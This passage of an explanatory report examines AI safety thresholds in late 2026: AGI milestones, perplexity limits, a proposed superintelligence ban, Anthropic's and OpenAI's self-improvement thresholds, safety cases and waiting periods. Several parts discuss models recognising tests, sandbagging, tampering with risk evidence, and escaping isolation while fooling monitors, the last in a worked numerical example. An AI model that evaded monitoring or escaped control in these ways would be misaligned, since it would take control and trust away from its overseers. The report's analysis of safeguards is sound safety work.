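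The companies updated their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake thus came to rely on a calendar date for the most valuable part of their deal. The expert panel is a better precedent for safety because it took the final decision away from the company that would benefit, but its members would still have needed a definition of AGI.

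### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

One piece of evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best model had scored below 1% in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 99.9%. It got that score using software with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. With the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, it scored 62.7%. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and by 7 September the AI researcher Gary Marcus was disputing the label, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

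The lower score is fairer for ranking models, since every model gets the same help, but the higher score is more relevant to safety, because users will give the model whatever software works best. But even a perfect score on puzzles would not show that a system can do most economically valuable work, and nobody had agreed beforehand that it would count as AGI.

Critics can usually tell that a model still lacks something, although they may find it hard to say exactly what. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published by Second Thoughts in August 2025, says this of the models of that time. It suggests that they lacked memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight, but calls each of these debatable. It compares AI to the computer-animated films shown at an annual conference, which looked real until the next year's films showed what had been missing. If people judge AGI in this way,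 they may keep moving the milestone as models improve.

The claim about AGI also didn't change any safeguards, because OpenAI's framework has no threshold based on AGI. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra had met, was imprecise too, but staff knew which controls went with it.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised a more practical milestone in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could take on like a new employee. It would go through onboarding, message colleagues, use the company's software and complete projects independently.

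This milestone is broader than the job-level anchors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which concern AI researchers, so a good test would need to cover many kinds of work. Testers could draw 200 vacancies at random from all jobs that people do remotely, fill half with people and half with the AI, and give both the same introduction and the same amount of a manager's time. After three months, each manager would decide whether to keep the new worker. If managers kept 80 of the 100 people and about as many of the AI workers, the AI would have reached the milestone.

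The result would be easy for the public to understand, but it would be slow to obtain and could come too late. Suppose managers kept the AI in only 30 of its 100 jobs. The AI would clearly have failed, yet those 30 might include most of the programming jobs, which matter far more to the pace of AI research than the jobs where it did badly.

The "drop-in" condition adds to the delay because it requires AI to fit into a workplace designed for people. Before AI meets that condition, AI companies can reorganise their research around what agents do well. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably while people kept their jobs.

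### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 would replace the milestone with a measurement, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts unfamiliar text. The model reads a passage one token (a short fragment of text) at a time, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the passage has *N* tokens, and *p*(*i*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, then:

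log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*i*)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, the same as if there were always two equally likely options. Better predictions lower perplexity towards 1.

The typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model behind OpenAI's results in mathematics. OpenAI publishes the negative logarithm of this probability, and its fall from 0.99 to 0.76 may look small. The percentages are geometric means and assume natural logarithms.

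#### How the score depends on the tokens

Different models divide text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200 nats. (The loss is the sum in the formula with its sign reversed, and a nat is its unit.) One model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

- 200/250 = 0.8, so the perplexity is exp(0.8) ≈ 2.23
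- 200/200 = 1.0, so the perplexity is exp(1.0) ≈ 2.72

The model with fewer, longer tokens looks worse, although it predicted the passage just as well. The difference of 0.2 in log-perplexity is almost as large as OpenAI's improvement from 0.99 to 0.76. Perplexity can therefore help compare models only when they are tested on the same data and split it into tokens the same way, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains.

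Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, according to thezvi. This divides the loss in bits by the text's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens. A loss of 200 nats is about 289 bits, so both models would score 0.289 on a 1,000-byte passage.

Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. Suleyman described this as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. (A base model is one that has finished pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, but not the later stages.)

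Developers would still need to agree on a set of test data, since some text is much easier to predict than other text. OpenAI's main set is its own codebase. If developers shared a set, a company could train its model on similar material and improve the score without making the model more capable in general. An outside body could reduce this risk by keeping the data secret and running the tests itself.

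#### What the essay of 22 November proposes

In the essay OpenAI published on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki argues that progress in pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects that, at that point, models will become better at recognising tests and the main methods of checking their alignment will become less reliable.

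Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had achieved something concrete in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

A limit of this kind is more practical than AGI because developers can track a model's loss throughout pretraining and stop if it reaches the limit. Testers can't check for AGI or the remote worker until they have a finished system. Developers may also be able to predict the loss in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

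Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data, which makes comparison hard. He also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about and does not measure the large gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers.

That omission is the most serious problem for a safety limit. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would still have allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2, which owed most of its gains to reasoning and other later training. A company close to the limit would have good reason to invest in that kind of training. Other evaluations would have to cover the resulting gains, and they have the usual problems that scores saturate and models can detect when they are being tested.

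It is also unclear how strongly perplexity predicts any particular ability. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's model became much better at mathematics as its score improved, but points out that many things were improving at the same time. He quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That supports Pachocki's worry about untested abilities, but it also means nobody knows whether a first limit of 0.70 would come too late or needlessly early. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

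thezvi still thinks the measure is useful and wants every developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders can compare them only within one company's family of models at first. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

#### Altman and Brockman's two principles

On 30 November, OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's broader proposal. Their first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. Their second principle is to require adequate safeguards at each new threshold.

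Altman and Brockman call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score is defined by how other people do on the same test, and perplexity has no such reference point. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at predicting tokens. A perplexity score therefore can't show how far a model's intelligence exceeds a person's, which is what the first principle is supposed to limit.

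Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify who would check that companies complied with the limits, though Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will require some judgement.

### A ban on superintelligence

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to write a general milestone into law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when they introduced it on 23 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

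The sponsors' definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement on 3 September, included any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition required an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

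The difference between the two wordings is large. The earlier wording would probably ban a system that beats people in 5 of 20 domains, equals them in 9 and does worse in 6, because it matches or exceeds human performance in 14. The later wording would not, because the system exceeds human performance in only 5. The earlier wording comes close to banning what Morris and colleagues define as "Competent" AGI.

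Neither wording specifies how to divide thinking into domains, or whether "human" means a typical person or an expert. This vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a company's policy, because an engineer needs to know before starting work whether the result would be illegal.

Under the bill's alternative test, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is tied directly to a harm and would cover a system with uneven abilities. But nobody can test for this capability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from smaller experiments, and would face the same difficulties developers already have in ruling out loss of control.

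Another part of Sanders and Casar's bill avoids both problems. It would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a summary of the bill defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, and a developer can calculate a system's total before training starts.

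A threshold of 10^25 operations would apply to a lot of models. Exame reports, for example, that Microsoft trained its latest base model on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. To reach 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 190 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of its rated speed. Computing power also measures only what went into a model, and as algorithms improve, the same 10^25 operations will produce more capable models.

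The word "superintelligence" may become harder to use in law. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that US government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

### What a general trigger could require

A threshold for a specific danger helps a company choose its safeguards. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company should block that help and protect the model's weights. Staff who learn only that a model is AGI, or that it has a log-perplexity of 0.70, have much less idea of what to do.

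A general trigger is therefore better suited to precautions that help against many dangers, such as closer monitoring, more outside testing, or a delay while people study the model. It would sometimes delay a model that turned out to be harmless, and any good it could have done in medicine or education. That loss is easier to justify for a few weeks of extra testing than for a permanent ban.

OpenAI's November proposal partly follows this approach. General ability would determine when developers had to stop, and a more specific test of whether people could still monitor the model would determine whether they could continue. But a company could monitor a model very well and still sell it to someone who wanted to make a weapon, so the company would need its biological threshold as well. It would also need that threshold for specialised models, because a model trained only on genetic sequences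 might help to design a dangerous virus even though it would be very bad at predicting OpenAI's code.

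## Are these thresholds arbitrary or unfalsifiable?

The numbers in these thresholds are partly arbitrary, but a bigger problem is that a company's claim not to have crossed a threshold is hard to falsify. Anthropic and OpenAI leave so much open to interpretation that very few possible observations could show such a claim to be wrong.

Critics say that the numbers are arbitrary, that nobody can measure the terms, that the companies judge themselves, and that the danger itself is speculative. A good reply to one of these charges may not answer the others.

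### Why two, or five?

AI progress at 1.9 times its normal pace is presumably about as dangerous as progress at twice that pace. Nothing known about the danger favors Anthropic's multiple of two or OpenAI's multiple of five over nearby multiples. Anthropic explains what it means by a doubling but not why it chose that multiple. It also doesn't explain why an AI system can count as a substitute for researchers at 4.9 times their cost but not at 5.1 times.

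Critics who want stricter thresholds have the same difficulty. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes a replacement for OpenAI's Critical level. It calls its own figure "somewhat arbitrary" but argues that the important thing is to commit to something concrete in advance. A reply to the post makes a political argument about where to put the line, saying that people will more readily accept a red line in the future than one that applies today.

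Any line on a continuum is partly a convention, but it can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 km/h is no more natural than one of 48, but it works because drivers can check their speed and all face the same limit. AI companies have no comparable way to measure their systems against a threshold, and they have chosen different thresholds.

Arbitrary thresholds have been more useful within a company than across the industry. When Anthropic reviewed its own experience in February 2026, it found that its thresholds had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and that other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds had done less than it hoped to create agreement about the risks. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

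A company could also derive its multiple from stated assumptions. Suppose it needs six months to put stricter safeguards in place and is willing to let a year's worth of normal progress happen in that time. The highest multiple it can accept is then 1 year / 0.5 years = 2. At a multiple of five, two and a half years' worth of normal progress would happen in those six months.

The cost limit could have a similar basis. If the cost of running an AI system halved every year, a system that cost five times as much as a researcher would match the researcher's cost in about 2.3 years. Critics could then dispute the preparation time or how fast costs fall, rather than the limit itself.

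### What is a "generational improvement"?

The forum post's complaint that OpenAI leaves terms undefined is more damaging. Nobody can tell whether two later models are as far apart as o1 and o3, and "several months" could mean three or nine. The post also says that OpenAI gives no test for its leading indicator, the "superhuman" research agent.

According to the critique, it is also doubtful that anyone could detect the acceleration, because measurement error might hide even a fivefold one. The critique cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms improve, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (presumably for the time their efficiency takes to double).

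This evidence is more of a problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's fivefold one. The top of the interval is about 3.2 times the bottom. If a company made two independent estimates with that much error, one for 2024 and one for a later year, they could differ by a factor of 2.3 by chance. The company therefore couldn't distinguish a doubling from noise, but it could detect a fivefold acceleration unless the errors were about twice as large on a log scale.

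The errors may be that large, because many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely. Even so, a threshold that companies reach earlier than OpenAI's would be harder to measure, because a smaller acceleration is harder to detect. This conflicts with the critique's demand for a threshold that is both earlier and easier to measure.

OpenAI could fix some of the vagueness by naming an index, stating how many points separated o1 from o3, and choosing a number of months. It has had a chance to do this, since Constantin reported in August that it was rewriting its framework. Outsiders with good access can also measure a change of pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was precise enough to rule out a fivefold acceleration, but not to confirm a doubling.

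AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI's biological threshold also doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat. But a trial could at least estimate the percentage a model enables, and the company could then choose a cutoff. Self-improvement doesn't yet have an agreed quantity to estimate.

### Would a two-month time horizon work better?

The critique proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold is clearly better than "superhuman" because METR publishes its estimates, and a prediction of when they will pass two months can be proven wrong.

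However, the critique does not specify whether "two months" means working time (about 350 hours) or calendar time (about 1,460 hours). Both are far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as the critique assumes, it will take under 16 months to rise from 16 hours to 350, but almost 23 months to reach 1,460.

METR's horizons measure working time, which suggests using the 350-hour figure. But the critique's estimate of "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare" fits calendar time better. The choice between them could move the halt by seven months.

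The rule would also need to specify how to handle uncertainty and cheating. With GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits left out, OpenAI could have continued if the rule used METR's best estimate, but would have had to halt in June if it used the upper end of the interval.

Testers could reduce the uncertainty by creating longer tasks. If they wrote 30 tasks of about 350 hours and paid three people to complete each one, the 31,500 hours of skilled work would cost $3.15 million at $100 an hour, which a large AI company or a government could afford. The work would take at least two months, and the testers would have to keep the tasks out of models' training data.

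Even a model with a longer time horizon might not be able to do research. It might complete a well-specified two-month engineering project but choose research questions that no conference reviewer finds interesting.

### Who decides that a company has not crossed?

OpenAI and Anthropic interpret their own thresholds, choose most of the evidence and make the final decision, so a company could be wrong without anyone being able to prove it.

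OpenAI's assessment of self-improvement in GPT-5.5 had no outside evaluators, but the critique lists several for the other risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated biology. CAISI also tested cybersecurity, as did the security company Irregular and the UK's AISI. Apollo Research tested for sandbagging. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI uses third-party evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them. AI Lab Watch calls this weaker but more honest than the 2023 framework, and says OpenAI did not carry out the independent audits that the earlier framework promised.

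At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions. They also propose changes to the policy, though the board must approve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required full external review only if the published report left out important information and the company had concluded that a model met the research threshold. If the company had wrongly concluded that a model did not meet the threshold, the policy would not have required the review that might have caught the mistake. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review.

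In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an earlier version of the policy, one participant objected to the chief executive's role because he has a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that he and the Responsible Scaling Officer only approve or reject a report arguing that a model has not crossed a threshold. Requiring a written argument helps because other people can criticise it, but whoever approves the argument also decides how strong it has to be.

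#### Did the rewordings clarify the threshold or loosen it?

Anthropic has changed its research threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024. The original wording, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, combined two abilities that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) separated.

| Version | What counts as crossing | Clarity | Difficulty of crossing |
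|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating effective scaling | Starting point | Starting point |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | Clearer | Similar |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Fixed baseline, but ambiguous about what "progress" means | Harder, because the entry-level threshold is gone |
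| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities | Clearer about "progress", but no fixed baseline | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest earlier rate | Clearer about slowdowns | Harder |

The April change is the hardest to classify. On its policy updates page, Anthropic described it as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. But in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company acknowledged "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

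The April revision partly clarified the threshold. It made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, though this also ruled out the easier way to meet the threshold. It also required automation to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, which the February wording had already implied by referring to what "a model could" do. The revision also made the threshold easier to meet by letting Anthropic count progress that it expected but had not yet seen.

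However, Anthropic also replaced the fixed period from 2018 to 2024 with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly. The new wording was easier to understand, but it was harder to check because outsiders can study what happened in those years but must rely on Anthropic to say what it would have expected.

The July change made the threshold harder to meet by adding another baseline and by requiring that the trend be "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where the April version had required only that it "could". Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is a reasonable ground for revising it. But the company raised the threshold in the same month that it stopped describing AI's contribution as "well short" of a doubling.

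#### Companies have reported crossings

The two main findings of 2026 show that companies cannot always avoid admitting that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September, and in November Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met under the stricter wording from July.

Crossing a threshold may now have milder consequences for Anthropic than before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor reports that the February rewrite replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

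Anthropic still promises to delay development if it reaches the research threshold with a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But a company that expects competition has less reason than before to deny that it has crossed the threshold. This makes an honest finding more likely, though the finding also has less effect on what the company does.

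Anthropic also has internal checks, such as sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. This makes it harder to hide a dishonest finding, but it might not help if most of those employees share the company's optimism.

### Could anything show that the danger is not real?

Even if companies could measure every threshold perfectly, a sceptic could object that the danger itself is speculative. If a model fails the tests, people who worry about catastrophe can say that the danger lies in the future. If a model passes and nothing bad happens, they can say that the safeguards worked or that the harm is still building up. A comment under the critique suggests that a large potential for gradual disempowerment may already exist, but its effects are delayed because society and other technologies have not caught up. A year without visible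 harm would be only weak evidence against this claim.

Checking whether a company has crossed a threshold does not require agreement about the danger. Someone who thinks faster AI progress would be harmless can reject the reason for having a threshold and still check whether the pace of progress has doubled.

Some of those reasons lead to predictions that could fail. Anthropic's threshold is meant to capture acceleration that is likely to continue. If the pace of progress settled at about twice its old rate throughout 2027, that would be evidence that AI had given research a one-time boost. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself only if each index point raises productivity by at least 15%. If better measurements stayed near their rough estimate of 9%, that would count against self-sustaining acceleration.

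Years without an incident can also count as evidence if people say beforehand how often they expect incidents. Suppose one theory predicts a 20% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident each year, while another predicts 2%. The chance of three years without an incident is 0.8³, or about 51%, under the first theory and 0.98³, or about 94%, under the second. After three such years, someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should give the first a probability of about 35%.

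Companies have dropped some of their concerns, as Anthropic did with replication and OpenAI with persuasion. But both mainly said that they had reassessed the threats or how to manage them, rather than that a prediction had failed. It is reasonable for sceptics to ask developers to publish what would make them relax a threshold, but not to demand conclusive proof of an irreversible harm before anyone takes precautions, because that proof would come too late.

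### What would make a threshold falsifiable?

Other people can check a threshold if it has a named metric, a baseline fixed in advance, an outside judge, and a stated result that counts as crossing it. An absolute limit, such as a score on a particular test, does not need a baseline.

| Wording | Named metric | Fixed baseline | Outside judge | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0, acceleration | No | Yes, 2018–2024 | No | Partly: two years' progress in one |
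| Anthropic 3.4, replacing staff | No | Partly: its own staff, who change | No | Partly: full replacement, within five times the cost |
| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | No | Partly: one past rate and one estimated rate | No | Partly: a doubling with a "plausible" cause |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | No | Yes, 2024 | Only if OpenAI chooses | No: the effect of a "highly performant" assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement (lagging indicator) | No | Yes, 2024 | Only if OpenAI chooses | Partly: five times the pace for "several months" |
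| OpenAI's perplexity proposal | Yes | Not needed | None named | No limit chosen yet |
| xAI, dishonesty | Yes, MASK | Not needed | None named | Yes, 50% |
| The critique's two-month horizon | Yes, but not yet reliable at that length | Not needed | Yes | Yes, once someone defines "two months" |

None of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds for automated research includes a metric. OpenAI's perplexity proposal does, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the plan does not specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach, how to measure it, or who would verify it. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the published scores because they come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft's test on the same data shows that OpenAI could give others access if it chose to.

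A threshold can be falsifiable without being useful. For example, xAI's dishonesty limit meets these criteria better than any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's wordings, but it is only weakly connected to loss of control.

A research threshold that met all four criteria might require METR to find that a company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, including unreleased models, had risen by at least 14 points in six months. That would be twice the baseline rate of 14 points a year. If the score rose by 9 points in those six months, the company would not have crossed the threshold, even if its staff or critics believed it had.

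Such a rule would have drawbacks. A company could cross the threshold by buying many more chips, even if AI had contributed little to its research. It could also train its models specifically for the tests in the index. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly because they might miss emerging risks or be too cautious. A company could reduce these problems by letting the outside judge consider other evidence, but the result would then depend more on judgement.

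Having an outside judge is the only one of the four criteria that a company could meet without first solving a measurement problem. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for the industry if third parties determined whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. METR's investigation showed that outsiders could independently estimate Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic still decided whether that pace met its threshold.

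## What can take the place of a line that cannot be measured?

Nothing yet fully replaces a measurable threshold, but a company can take precautions without one. It can act as if a model had crossed the threshold, argue that the risk is low, respond to earlier and milder signs, wait for a fixed time, or let outsiders examine its evidence. All of these leave something to the company's judgement. A waiting period leaves the least, because anyone with access to the company's records can check how long it waited.

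### Acting as if the model had crossed

Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting to determine whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, its old threshold for AI that could replace a junior researcher.

If a company has to write the report whether or not a model crosses the threshold, it gains less by finding that the model is just below it. Its staff can also spend their time working out how the model might cause damage, rather than what counts as a junior researcher's job.

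Taking precautions before a crossing is confirmed works best when the precautions are undemanding. A report takes staff time, whereas a halt in development could lose a company its lead, so a company that can no longer rule out a crossing is likely to adopt only the lighter requirements early.

The main objection is that the company has too much discretion. Anthropic chose which requirement to apply early, and it had to judge which models were "clearly" more capable. Three months after making the promise, it replaced both the threshold and the policy behind it.

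### Arguments in place of levels

Anthropic's earlier policies attached a list of controls to each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument on three points:

- Outsiders, including teams backed by leading states, will not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing its models.
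- Malicious insiders will not either, even if they have the highest level of access. The necessary controls would probably have to cover the chief executive.
- The models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

By then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer should also consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

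Anthropic makes its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones it thinks add significantly to the risk from misalignment or automated research. Each report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

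These reports resemble safety cases, the structured arguments that other safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI wants to apply the idea before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

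By November OpenAI was using safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it knows less about how the model will behave. It gets teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

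A made-up example shows how such an argument works and where it can fail. In tests, a model escapes its isolated environment in 1 of every 100 attempts, and monitors catch 95% of simulated escapes. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1 attempt in 2,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at fooling monitors. If the monitors catch only half of real escapes, the figure rises to 1 in 200. The company could present the first figure in good faith, and a reader who saw only the test results might not notice the problem.

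Arguments like this depend on the company's own evidence, and there is no agreed standard for how strong the arguments have to be. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. METR has already judged one of Anthropic's arguments about automated research to be inadequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the findings, which leaves open how often it does.

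Outside review could help, and Anthropic has set fairly strict terms for it. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, must have no financial interest in the company, and can publish their disagreements. But the policy lets Anthropic send them the report after the chief executive has approved it, and they then have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come too late to affect the decision.

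It is also unclear when this review is compulsory. The requirement applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. But the November determination rested on Anthropic's overall pace and the models it expected to build, so it is open to dispute whether any existing model is "highly capable".

### OpenAI's unfinished framework

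OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In September it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, and later that month it was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices.

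The April 2025 wording on self-improvement therefore still applies. OpenAI describes the danger as "new challenges for human control of AI systems". The Critical level is unchanged, so the objections in the May critique still apply.

OpenAI's practice is now stricter than this threshold requires, since its monitoring and safety reviews apply to models well below the Critical level for self-improvement. But the company says its guidelines for safety cases are early and that it expects them to change. Until it puts them into the framework, outsiders will find it hard to tell which are commitments.

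### Earlier and weaker triggers

Anthropic accepts that adding earlier, milder thresholds for automated research may be sensible. It had not added any by version 3.4 of its policy, but its rules for Risk Reports work in a similar way. If the company uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, the next report must cover it. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

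The first of these rules depends on how Anthropic uses a model, which the company can check in its own records. It could base a series of triggers on other records too. For example, it might commission an outside review when Claude leads 25% of its research, restrict what its agents can change at 50%, and delay its next training run at 75%. Claude's share was 26% in August, so the review would have started well before the November determination. The percentages could be rough, because an unnecessary review does little harm.

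But signs that are easy to measure tend to be less closely tied to the danger. Claude could lead 75% of the research tasks while people still did all the work that limited the pace. The company would also choose and grade the tasks, so it could delay a trigger by grading them strictly. And early triggers don't remove the need for a later decision, as Anthropic found once its models had passed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint.

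### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law for frontier AI that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which could grow over time.

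A waiting period sets a minimum time for each step of recursive self-improvement. However fast the research becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most six steps a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. The company only has to record when training ended and when researchers began to use the model. It doesn't have to calculate an acceleration multiplier, choose a baseline or work out whether AI caused a speed-up.

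The wait also has a larger effect when AI is speeding up research more. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the time lost is:

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait |
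|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But if each AI model is only slightly better than the last, the delay is small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in his September essay that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

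Those results come from a single forecasting model, and the delay would presumably be longer if successive models differed more. Even four months could be valuable if people used it well. However, METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar study of each new model would not fit into a 60-day wait.

#### Which models have to wait?

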